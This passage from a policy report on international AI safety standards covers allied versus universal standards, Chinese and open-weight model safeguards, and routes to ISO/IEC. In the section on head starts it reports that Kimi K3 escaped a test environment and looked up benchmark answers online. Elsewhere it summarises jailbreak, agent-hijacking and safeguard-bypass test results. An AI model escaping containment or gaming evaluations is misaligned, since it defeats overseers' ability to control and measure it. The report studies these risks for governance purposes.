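Supporters of small groups can reply that other countries often adopt rules they had no part in writing. The usual example is the Brussels effect, the tendency of EU rules to spread beyond the EU. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* attributes it to both the size of the EU's consumer market and its reputation as a regulator.

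Because the EU market is so large, a company may apply an EU rule to everything it sells. When the EU required a common charging port for phones, Apple switched new iPhones to it worldwide. Scholars call this the de facto Brussels effect. In the de jure version, other governments copy the EU's law because they trust its regulators or find it a convenient template, as many did with data protection.

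In 2024 Kristina Fort suggested that standards from the AI safety institutes could spread in a similar way and called this "the AISI effect". Other countries would copy the standards because of the institutes' reputation, especially if the standards were binding in the institutes' own countries. Fort thought some of this could happen even if only the United States and China agreed on a standard, because the largest AI powers would support it.

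Iyer (2024) reported in *From Safety to Innovation* that seven jurisdictions had some version of an AI safety institute by October 2024 and that India was consulting on one. China created its counterpart four months later. But a country can build an institute without adopting anyone else's standards, so this copying is only weak evidence for the effect Fort described.

There is less evidence that the standards have spread. The Network's guide is only five months old, and no government appears to have made it compulsory. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, from the American think tank CEPA, describes the British institute as respected in both Washington and Brussels but unable to impose decisions on governments or companies. It quotes a specialist who doubted that any single outside evaluator could set global standards. The institutes seem to have the reputation that Fort's theory requires,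 but not the binding rules.

The best sign of an AISI effect so far is the Paris Call, a declaration from November 2026. Its signatories, including non-members Finland, Norway, Bahrain and Sierra Leone, recognised that the Network could help make evaluation methods and results comparable across regions. They treated an exclusive group as a useful source of methods for countries outside it, though they did not promise to follow its guide.

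The case for a Brussels effect is stronger in frontier safety. A developer normally tests a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it anywhere, so if it follows the EU's code of practice, customers in Brazil benefit from the same tests as customers in Belgium. OpenAI cited the code when it revised its safety framework. But California's law encouraged such frameworks too, and several companies had them before the code or the law existed. The EU probably strengthened and standardised an existing practice.

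Few governments outside Europe, if any, seem to have closely copied the EU's frontier rules. In 2026 the EU also postponed the AI Act's obligations for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, by 16 months. Those obligations are separate from the rules for frontier models, but the delay may make other legislatures less eager to copy the Act.

Neither effect has yet produced a common threshold, and neither can until the EU or the institutes set one. Market size also has less influence over a developer that earns little in that market. The reply to the excluded countries is therefore only partly right, because exclusive rules can spread, but those that have spread in frontier safety so far are mostly duties to have a policy and carry out tests.

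### The competing forums in December 2026

Governments have started or proposed several larger forums, most of them in the past six months. None has yet produced a test method or a threshold.

| Initiative | Who supports it | Who is missing | Technical content |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's Action Plan, July 2025 | China alone | It had no signatories | Support for standards work in the ITU, ISO and IEC |
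| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | 38 founding members, including China, Russia, Brazil and Kenya | The United States and every other Western power | A mandate to align technical standards |
| UN dialogue and November call | All 193 UN members took part in the dialogue | Nobody, though the United States kept a low profile | A request for common baselines and evaluation methods |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 18 leaders and 11 AI executives by 23 November | The United States and China, as well as Google and Meta on the early lists | Plans for a common reporting format and a shared repository |
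| Manchester Compact, proposed for 2027 | Britain | No other government has signed, since there is no text yet | Broad principles only |

#### China's plan and its new organisation

China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan three days after the White House released its own AI plan. The Chinese plan has 13 points, according to ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025). China wanted national standards bodies to talk to one another and to work faster on technical standards for security, industrial use and ethics. It also proposed a unified system of standards for computing power, which would matter to countries building data centres with Chinese help. China thus sought to make more use of the existing universal bodies, without creating a rival to them.

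The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) could become such a rival. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and eight more joined soon afterwards. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists all 37 members, including 16 in Asia and 13 in Africa. More than a third are African, although experts at the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised said that few African countries had taken part.

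One of WAICO's official functions is to align governance rules and technical standards, according to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law. Any state can apply to join, and its council decides whether to admit it. The council tries to reach consensus first but can act with two-thirds of the votes if that fails. These rules make WAICO more open than the Network.

It is much less clear what WAICO will do. *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026) reports that China's legislature ratified the agreement in November and that the foreign ministry then spoke of 38 founding members. The ministry said the immediate priorities were practical cooperation and building capacity in poorer countries. The agreement needs only three ratifications to take effect, and if just three countries had ratified it, two of them could meet and take decisions for the whole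 organisation.

Most members have limited technical ability, and SESEC considers it an open question whether they will adopt Chinese-led standards in practice. They could do so without a vote, because a ministry that receives Chinese training, software and test data may keep using the methods that came with them.

#### The UN's call for a framework

The UN has the best claim to give everyone a say. António Guterres, its secretary-general, noted that 111 of the countries at the July dialogue had never taken part in a discussion on AI. At the Bridgetown summit he called for a multilateral framework with shared safety measures, common approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models. He wanted countries to develop it within a year, according to *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), a report from Xinhua, China's state news agency.

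Guterres was more specific at the Security Council the next day, where he asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify their risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). These are the right subjects, but no UN body is currently responsible for writing the methods. The scientific panel decided not to make policy recommendations because it thought they would politicise its evidence. The dialogue's mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to hold governments to the deadline.

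#### The Paris Call

France's declaration, published in full by the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), has more technical content. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, supported by common technical standards. They agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold test tools and protocols for red teaming. Developers promised ways to shut down models under their control.

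The Dutch list has nine governments, including Britain, Canada and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* noted that the declaration is open to new signatories, and President Emmanuel Macron counted 18 national leaders two weeks later. But half of the Frontier Model Forum's members and every Chinese developer were missing from the list.

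*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth. The declaration's wording supports this criticism. Developers agreed to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the declaration does not specify who decides when that is.

Macron has suggested giving the Paris principles more force by making their acceptance a condition of market access. That would get companies' attention, but the principles are too vague for officials to check compliance, and a WTO panel would be unlikely to treat them as an international standard. The reporting format, which has yet to be written, would be a better basis because officials could at least check whether a company had filled it in.

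#### Britain's proposed compact

On 30 November British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His government proposed using its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

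The G20 is much smaller than the UN but includes the United States, China and India. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain needs both the United States and China for the plan to work. Britain also coordinates the Network, so it could offer the Network's guide as a starting point for the technical part. Other G20 members might be more willing to accept the guide if they could change it.

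Britain intends to seek this agreement before introducing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the talks drag on, British developers could have neither a global standard nor a national one.

### Are rival blocs of standards forming?

The membership lists give some reason to think so. No country on the Dutch list of Paris signatories is on SESEC's list of WAICO members, and Kenya is the only Network member on SESEC's list. Some experts whom Tanner and colleagues heard from also worried that WAICO and Pax Silica, an American-led group on technology supply chains, would together encourage people to see AI governance as a contest between two sides.

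Other lists of members and signatories fit this pattern poorly. Kazakhstan has joined both Pax Silica and WAICO. The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) reported that China, France, India and the EU all signed a declaration at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, while the United States and Britain did not. Many governments evidently join whatever seems useful and do not regard a signature as a promise to stay out of other groups.

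So far, countries have formed overlapping diplomatic groups rather than blocs with rival standards. The Network has published a guide to testing, but WAICO has published nothing comparable, and both the United States and China still work in SC 42. There is also no penalty yet for using the other side's method. One of the groups, however, has a mandate that could lead to separate standards later.

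Kenya may be an early test case because it belongs to both the Network and WAICO. If WAICO gave Kenya a laboratory that used Chinese test methods, tests there might give a different result for a model than tests that followed the Network's guide. Kenyan officials would then have to decide which result to accept, and companies selling AI in Kenya would start preparing for the test that officials chose.

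## Developers left outside allied standards

The Network's guide is public, but nobody can make a company in Beijing follow it. If that company released a model that helped people build weapons, careful testing in California would not undo the damage. Supporters can therefore argue that universal standards would be safer as well as fairer. Whether they are right depends on the kind of danger and on how careful the developers outside allied standards already are.

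### When one careless developer matters most

A public good benefits everyone, including people who did nothing to provide it. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good was the sum of what each person contributed, a rule that later writers called total effort. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two alternatives. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets only what the smallest contribution provides. For example, on a low island where each family looks after part of the sea wall, the lowest part determines whether the island floods. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts, as when several laboratories look for a vaccine and one finds it.

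If xᵢ is developer i's contribution and X is the safety everyone gets, the weakest-link rule is X = min(xᵢ), as Hirshleifer (1985) wrote it in a short correction to his earlier paper. The total-effort rule uses the sum instead of the minimum, and the best-shot rule uses the maximum.

Misuse of open-weight models comes closest to the weakest-link rule. An attacker who can download any of several models will choose one with weak safeguards, and the safeguards on the others won't protect the victim. The weak link is the least careful developer among those whose models are capable enough for the attack.

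Accidents in deployment mostly follow the total-effort rule. If an AI agent deletes a hospital's records, that hospital's patients suffer most of the harm, and any developer that makes its agents more reliable reduces such accidents. An allied standard would therefore do good in proportion to how many people used its members' models, whatever Chinese companies did.

Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and nobody can stop it, is harder to classify. One failure anywhere could harm everyone, as in a weakest-link problem. But a careful developer could also fail, so extra precautions by any capable developer would reduce the danger at least a little.

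Some kinds of defence are best-shot goods, which depend on the strongest single contribution. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave trusted defenders early access to its Claude Mythos Preview model, and that they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. One company's model was enough to find the flaws, although other people still had to fix them.

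Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted that people would free-ride least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule, and their experiments strongly confirmed this. This is mildly encouraging, because a developer that knew it was the weakest link would have a good reason to improve. But a company can keep the profits from a risky release while the public bears most of the danger, so it may care less about the shared good than the theory assumes.

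### An example with invented figures

Suppose six companies build frontier models. Four belong to an allied standards group, and each has a 2% chance of causing a disaster in a given year. The other two are outside the group, and each has a 4% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance that all six avoid a disaster that year is 0.98⁴ × 0.96², or 85.0%, which leaves a 15.0% chance of at least one.

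A strict allied standard would cut each covered developer's risk to 0.5% but leave outsiders' risk unchanged. A weaker universal standard would halve everyone's risk. The table shows the yearly chance of at least one disaster, including a second case in which outsiders start at only 1%.

| | Outsiders start at 4% | Outsiders start at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| No standard | 15.0% | 9.6% |
| Strict allied standard | 9.7% | 3.9% |
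| Weaker universal standard | 7.7% | 4.9% |

With these figures, the universal standard is better if the outsiders start out more dangerous than the insiders, at above about 2%, and the allied standard is better if they start below that. In a pure weakest-link problem, the allied standard would achieve nothing in the first case, because the least careful developers would still be at 4%.

The model treats every disaster as equally bad and every company as equally capable. It also treats the risks as independent, although a jailbreak that works on one company's AI system may work on another's. Finally, it leaves out how customers and outside companies might respond to an allied standard. A strict standard might send some customers to less careful companies, but the outsiders might also copy part of it. If copying cut their risk from 4% to 3%, the allied standard would do about as well as the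 universal one.

The model's most serious omission is delay, because it starts both standards on the same day. Suppose instead that the allied standard applies for five years, while everyone waits three years for the universal one and does nothing new in the meantime. With outsiders at 4%, the chance of at least one disaster over the five years is 40% under the allied standard and 48% under the universal one. The universal standard gives the lower chance only if it arrives within about 15 months, but SC 42 took almost 46 months to produce its overview of AI testing.

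### How far behind Chinese and open-weight models are

Most estimates put outsiders' models a few months behind, though they differ in what they compare. Outsiders' carelessness would matter much less if the gap were years.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many test results into one index of general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the date when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score.

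| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI (2026) | China's DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier, spring 2026 | About 8 months |
| UK AISI | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and the closed frontier, cyber abilities only | 4 to 7 months |
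| Raschka | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and the closed frontier, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

The choice of tests explains some of the disagreement. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was only about two months behind. CAISI's estimate is more reliable because it chose its benchmarks before seeing any results and included some private ones. V4 Pro scored 90% on graduate-level science questions, close to the 96% scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but only 44% against 78% on a private software test that it could not have seen in training.

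A model can also be closer to the frontier in a dangerous skill than its general abilities suggest. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, had general abilities similar to those of an American model from December, but cyber abilities that matched those of one from February. The cyber gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that UK AISI measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

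The gap between Chinese models and the frontier could widen again. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggested in late November that export controls, chip problems and the crackdown on distillation might leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. Companies may also have stronger unreleased models, so none of these estimates describes the true frontier.

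### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI has published the most detailed outside tests of Chinese models, although it has not tested safeguards every time.

| Model and date of report | Ability | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Three DeepSeek models, September 2025 | Best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks | Best DeepSeek model answered 94% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak, against 8% for American models |
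| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | A modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1 | No results |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | About 8 months behind | No results |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Probably the most capable open-weight model at release | Mixed |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Ahead of GLM-5.2 on cyber tasks but well behind the best American models | Did not stop cyberattack tasks |

For the first report, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Besides the jailbreak results, it found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. In a simulated environment, some of the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

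Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, used the results to argue that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The agency had orders to evaluate "adversary AI", which gave it a reason to look for faults, and it built some of the benchmarks itself. But small choices in the test can't explain a difference as large as 94% to 8%.

The report on GLM-5.2 is more favourable. CAISI gave the model 30 clearly malicious cyber requests, first directly and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them both times, and none of the 31 public hijacking attacks CAISI tried on its agents succeeded. The model answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American ones.

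The model did far worse when nobody mentioned a malicious purpose. It never refused on ten tasks that involved turning a software flaw into a working attack, so an attacker could still get help by leaving out the reason. Many legitimate security researchers do this kind of work, so refusing every such task would hurt defenders too.

These results are not directly comparable with those of American models. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai applies to its online service, but tested the American models with their companies' filters on. The comparison is reasonable for judging what an attacker could do with a downloaded model, but it could understate how much protection Z.ai gives its own customers. The tests also favored GLM-5.2 in one way, because they did not include techniques for removing a downloaded model's refusals altogether.

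The simulated company network that Kimi K3 attacked would have taken a human expert about 20 hours to get through, but it had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. CAISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended companies if someone gave it initial access.

### What Chinese developers do about safety

Moonshot took a more cautious approach with its next model. In October 2026 the company said it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, because it did not want to push the limits of what freely available models could do. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores from Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

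- Kimi K3: 33.3%
- Kimi K3.1 Pro as released: 81%
- a version of K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts: 90.5%
- DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash: 85.7%

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released version still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor, so the public got a much better hacking tool. An attacker deterred by the cuts could also download DeepSeek's model, which scored higher. This is a small-scale example of the weakest-link problem. It arose between two Chinese companies, so Moonshot has as much reason as US officials to want a rule that covers DeepSeek.

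Z.ai took a different precaution by delaying the release of GLM-5.3's weights. In August it said the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would wait two weeks while it strengthened its controls, Axios reported. Vetted security partners took part in the evaluation during that time, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying an open release (ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*, 2026).

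Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, so someone else should repeat the test. But even if the true rates were half as high, the safeguards would not stop a determined attacker.

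Most Chinese releases come with much less information than these. SemiAnalysis, a California research firm, looked for safety results for 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found results for 31 models (3.6%), only nine of which had them by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only three documents covered cyberattack or biological abilities, according to Antipov's *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (2026), an article on a Russian security site.

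Many of the 857 models were probably minor and posed little danger, and a count of American releases by the same method would show how unusual the Chinese figure is. These figures also cover only published tests, and the companies may have run others privately. But a customer or foreign government cannot rely on a test it has never heard of. A common reporting format could fix this problem without much argument over thresholds.

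On 13 July 2026 a research centre under China's industry ministry invited companies and experts to help build its own AI safety benchmark, because it considered existing frameworks inadequate. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists the benchmark's six dimensions as content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. The benchmark will cover 31 risks, including jailbreaks, data leaks and hallucinations, and will combine automated stress tests with human oversight.

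This overlaps a good deal with what the Network has tested, including its multilingual work on jailbreaks and privacy. None of the six dimensions specifically covers whether a model could help make a biological weapon or escape its developer's control, although some of the 31 risks may. A separate government framework from September mentions AI that improves itself, deceives its evaluators or breaks out of an isolated environment. Antipov says the framework sets no compulsory thresholds for the most capable models, and that Chinese rules deal mostly with applications, content and agents. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 impose duties above a set amount of training computation, but neither sets a limit on a model's dangerous abilities.

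The leading Chinese developers do have safeguards, and not using allied standards doesn't in itself make them careless. But on the available evidence their safeguards are weaker, and they publish too little for anyone to judge most of their testing. For misuse of open weights, it is therefore more realistic to assume that developers outside allied standards carry the higher risk.

Some developers in allied countries, such as xAI, Cohere and Naver, also do not belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Membership does not prevent a developer from releasing a model openly. Amazon, a member, published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026, and Raschka found that it matched the level closed models had reached about six months earlier. Users who download Ergo can try to remove its safeguards, just as they can with a Chinese model.

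### What a head start is worth

Supporters of allied standards can reply that outside developers are behind, so rules for the leading developers cover the most dangerous models first. This argument holds for only a few months at a time. An outside developer's model that can break into a poorly defended hospital's computer systems is just as dangerous when the leading developers have a better one.

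Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and limited access to it. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. Fasano and colleagues consider the two models similar in that both can build complete cyberattacks without human help. Defenders therefore had a head start of about four months. They used it well, but many organisations need longer than that to update old software.

The head start should help more against loss of control. The first model able to evade its developer's control will probably come from a leading company, and most of those are American. If allied standards kept that model contained, researchers might learn how to control such models before outsiders built them. But outsiders already have smaller control problems. Constantin writes that in August, Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online.

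### Copying without joining

Outsiders might also adopt allied practice without joining the group, and in the invented example modest copying was enough to close the gap between the two standards. Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments, and its two-week delay for GLM-5.3 resembles the limited releases that American companies use for their most capable models. However, OpenAI and Anthropic keep their restrictions in place, while Z.ai's ended when it published the weights.

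We can't tell how much of this is copying. Moonshot and Z.ai may have reached the same ideas independently, or may have wanted to avoid trouble with Beijing or Washington. The White House accused Moonshot in July of using banned American chips, which gave the company a reason to look responsible. For safety, the motive matters less than whether the practice lasts, which it is too early to know.

Copying also has limits. A company can follow a published method for recording test results, but it can't copy secret test questions or a threshold it has never seen. It can also adopt only the easy parts. Delaying a release by two weeks is a small sacrifice compared with keeping the weights private, which would remove much of what attracts users to an open model.

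### Certifying countries instead of companies

Allied governments could try to make outsiders comply by controlling access to their markets. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed doing this through "jurisdictional certification" in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international organisation would certify countries, and each country would regulate its own companies.

The organisation would agree on minimum standards for overseeing AI, then audit whether each country had put them into law and enforced them. Countries that passed would refuse to import goods with uncertified AI anywhere in their supply chains, and could also refuse to export chips and other AI inputs to countries that failed. Trager and colleagues borrowed parts of the plan from aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering, where international bodies already set standards and assess how well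 governments apply them.

One advantage of the plan over a club of companies is that a certified country would have to regulate every frontier developer on its territory, so Cohere and Naver could not avoid the rules by staying out of the Forum. The plan would also give Chinese companies a commercial reason to want good regulation at home, because many of them hope to sell more abroad.

It would work best for products that customs officers and buyers can identify, such as robots or a paid cloud service, and badly for open weights, where outsiders matter most. A border check cannot stop a download, and a factory could use an uncertified model to design a car part without leaving a trace in the part. Governments could ban companies from using such models, but criminals would ignore it.

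The threat to withhold chips is also weaker than it was in 2023. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips to China, so China has less to lose. Offering to relax those controls in return for certification would probably be more persuasive, but the United States would have to give up a policy it values for other reasons.

The organisation would need thresholds that nobody has yet agreed on, and it would have to be willing to fail a powerful country. An honest auditor might have to refuse a certificate to the United States, where most of the leading developers work, because its federal review of new models is voluntary.

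## Developing practice among allies and then taking it to ISO/IEC

Certifying countries would require standards that most of them accept, and no universal body has written any for dangerous capabilities. One proposal, called incubation, is for a small group of allies to develop a practice, try it out and submit it to a universal body once it works. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* suggests that the institutes could do this through SC 42. They would have the speed and skill of a small group while developing the practice, and adoption by ISO and IEC would then give it legitimacy and reach.

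For incubation to succeed, four things have to be true of the same text:

1. The small group can finish it.
2. A universal body will accept it without removing what makes it useful.
3. Countries that did not help to develop it will then use it.
4. All this happens while the text is still worth using.

Texts that meet some of these conditions are easy to find. Allies have finished a guide to keeping test records, and other countries might readily accept it, but good records alone will not stop a dangerous release. An agreed capability threshold could do much more, but the allies have not written one.

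### How a text gets into ISO and IEC

Normally, a country's member organisation proposes a new project. The British institute, for example, would have to persuade the British Standards Institution to propose its text. The proposer can attach a full draft. Under an older version of the rules, ISO/IEC's *Options for development of a project* (2012), a working group then studied that draft instead of writing its own. Attaching a draft saves some work, but the text still goes through SC 42's usual comments and ballots.

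An outside organisation can also apply for liaison status. The closest form lets it see drafts, send experts to working groups and propose projects, but not vote. ISO and IEC have traditionally required such an organisation to be a non-profit legal entity, to have members from around the world or a broad region, and to win approval from two-thirds of the committee's voting members. The Frontier Model Forum is a legal entity, but its six members are all American. The Network does not appear to be a legal entity, so a member country would probably have to act for it.

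Two faster routes existed until October 2026. Under the fast-track procedure, a national body or liaison organisation could send an existing standard straight to the enquiry ballot. JTC 1 also let approved outside organisations submit specifications they had already published, a process called transposition. If a fast-track ballot failed, a meeting could still revise the text so that it passed. *Overview of Fast Track Process from Subcommittee Perspective* explains that the revised text had to meet the voting criteria by the end of the meeting, and that a country had to attend to register its disagreement.

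Two office document formats show how differently these routes could turn out. OASIS, a consortium that writes software standards, took its OpenDocument format through transposition in about a year, in 2005 and 2006. Microsoft's rival format, Office Open XML, entered the fast track in December 2006 and failed its first ballot. It passed in April 2008, after a week-long meeting revised the text of about 6,000 pages. China, which had already published its own document format, voted against it.

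The 2026 Directives replaced both routes with a single adoption process, which has one procedure for proposals from committees and liaison organisations and another for proposals from "Recognized Submitters".

| Route | Who can start it | Vote | Usual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| New project | A national body, among others | Two-thirds of participating members to begin, then the later ballots | About 2 to 4 years |
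| Liaison | An outside organisation that the committee accepts | None for the organisation itself | Same as the project it contributes to |
| Fast track, until October 2026 | A national body or liaison organisation | Enquiry ballot, with a possible rescue meeting | About 1 to 2 years |
| Transposition, until October 2026 | An organisation that JTC 1 had approved | All of JTC 1 | About 1 to 2 years |
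| Adoption, since October 2026 | A committee, liaison organisation or Recognized Submitter | Set by the new procedure | No record yet |

The faster routes save time mainly by giving other countries less chance to change the text. When OASIS was preparing to submit a format for security warnings in 2023, it planned to show a draft of its explanatory report to JTC 1's cybersecurity experts beforehand, because the official ballot would go to the whole of JTC 1 instead of to them. But OASIS would not "accept substantive technical changes", since it had already approved the work. That is tolerable for a file format, but with an AI safety test it would mean asking India, Brazil and China to accept or reject an allied text as it stood. The allies would then lose much of the legitimacy that made ISO and IEC attractive.

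### NIST's zero drafts

The United States is already trying something close to incubation, although NIST develops the texts with the public rather than with a closed group of allies. In March 2025 NIST launched a pilot project to write "zero drafts", which are proposed standards made as complete as possible before they go to a standards body. NIST publishes an outline, collects comments, then writes and revises a draft before submitting it. People had repeatedly told the agency that AI standards needed to come faster and involve a wider range of experts, which are difficult goals to meet together.

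The pilot has not been especially fast. NIST chose two of its four initial topics. On the first, the documentation of datasets and models, it published its *Extended Outline* (2025) in September 2025 and a full draft in July 2026, with comments due by 16 September. The second, testing and evaluation, matters more for frontier safety but was still only an outline at the end of July.

Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) write in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* that once the first draft is final, NIST will send it to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in SC 42. If INCITS/AI proposes it and SC 42 accepts it, other countries can change it in the usual way, and NIST will be "just one voice among many". The draft already follows ISO/IEC's conventions, using "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation, so SC 42 would not have to rewrite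 it for style.

The documentation draft covers only a model's architecture and parameters. It leaves out filters that block dangerous answers, because NIST considers documentation of whole systems less mature. A developer could therefore follow the draft carefully and still reveal little about some of its own most important safeguards. The testing draft will provide a general framework rather than focus on particular methods. Neither draft would explain how to test whether a model can help with a biological weapon.

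NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft guide to measuring uplift, is closer to frontier safety. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST, NSA and CISA, is also closer. It sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an AI agent breaks its operator's controls without being told to. They include monitoring the agent, keeping evidence, shutting down unwanted activity and checking containment before restarting. The NSA helped write the document, but anyone may share it, so secrecy would not prevent NIST from submitting it to SC 42. An international committee would at least have to change the vocabulary, because the document uses "super intelligence" where ISO and IEC use "artificial intelligence".

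SC 42 is already developing a related standard, ISO/IEC 25870, which would set a common data format for reporting AI incidents. According to NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026), NIST provides the editor. If the project succeeds, American and Chinese developers could describe an incident in the same way even if their governments disagreed about when to report it. The INCITS project on frontier AI risks might also lead to an American proposal in SC 42.

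### What the Network could hand over

The Network's July guide is the allied text closest to being ready for ISO and IEC. No member appears to have announced a plan to submit it, but any member country's standards body could propose it. SC 42 requires experts from five countries, and the Network has enough members to supply them. The guide might fit best as a new part of SC 42's existing series on testing AI.

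| Part of the guide | Could it travel? | What SC 42 would need to do |
|---|---|---|
| Records of the model, provider, settings and logs | Yes | Decide which records to require |
| Separate questions for tuning and for the final test | Yes | Keep the suggested shares as recommendations |
| Defining the purpose of a test | Yes | Make the terms match ISO's vocabulary |
| Choosing benchmarks | Partly | Keep the criteria but avoid a fixed list |
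| Drawing out a model's full ability | Partly | Agree on a minimum effort |
| Detecting whether a model recognises a test | Not yet | Wait for better research |

NIST's priorities support this division. In March 2026 it still considered testing methods ready for standardisation but thought datasets for testing needed more scientific work first. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced the American draft behind the guide, was cautious even about methods, saying that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge".

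The items that would be easiest for countries outside the alliance to adopt are also those that require the least agreement about danger. A Chinese laboratory could record its settings and logs as the allied standard specifies without accepting any American view of when a model is too risky to release.

### The Common Criteria and China

The best precedent for developing a standard among allies before taking it to ISO/IEC is the Common Criteria, which is used to evaluate the security of computer products such as firewalls and smart cards. By the early 1990s the United States, Canada and several European countries had separate criteria, so a company might have to pay for several evaluations of one product. Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States decided to merge their criteria.

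| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 1993 | The six countries begin the joint project |
| January 1996 | They finish version 1.0 |
| April 1996 | ISO agrees to circulate it as a committee draft |
| December 1999 | ISO and IEC publish a revised text as ISO/IEC 15408 |
| March 2001 | China publishes an identical national standard, GB/T 18336 |

China has since updated GB/T 18336 three times to follow newer international editions. All four premises held in this case. A few Western governments, through agencies that included the NSA, wrote a security standard, and China adopted it only 15 months after ISO and IEC published it.

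China did not accept foreign certificates, however. Five Western countries agreed in 1998 to recognise one another's Common Criteria certificates. The resulting arrangement now has about 30 members, but China has never joined. In 2008 China announced compulsory certification for 13 kinds of security product, with testing in Chinese laboratories. After foreign governments objected, it limited the requirement to products that its own government buys. A firewall certified in Germany still had to be tested again in China before a Chinese ministry could buy it.

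Even the countries that trust each other limit that trust. In 2014 they stopped automatically recognising certificates based on the more demanding evaluations, except for product types where they had agreed on detailed requirements.

Two features of the standard made it easy for China to adopt. It does not cover how to judge the strength of encryption algorithms, a subject on which governments closely guard their knowledge. It also has seven levels of thoroughness and lets the buyer choose among them. So the six countries never had to reveal their most sensitive methods or persuade China to accept a particular level of risk.

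An AI testing standard that left secret questions and thresholds to each government could follow the same plan. The United States might still refuse to trust a result from Beijing, but its experts could see which settings the laboratory had used and how much effort it had put into the test.

### Money laundering and missiles

Seven rich democracies created both of the other precedents, but China joined only one. Neither group took its rules to ISO or IEC, so the two cases are mainly evidence of whether outsiders adopt rules they had no part in writing.

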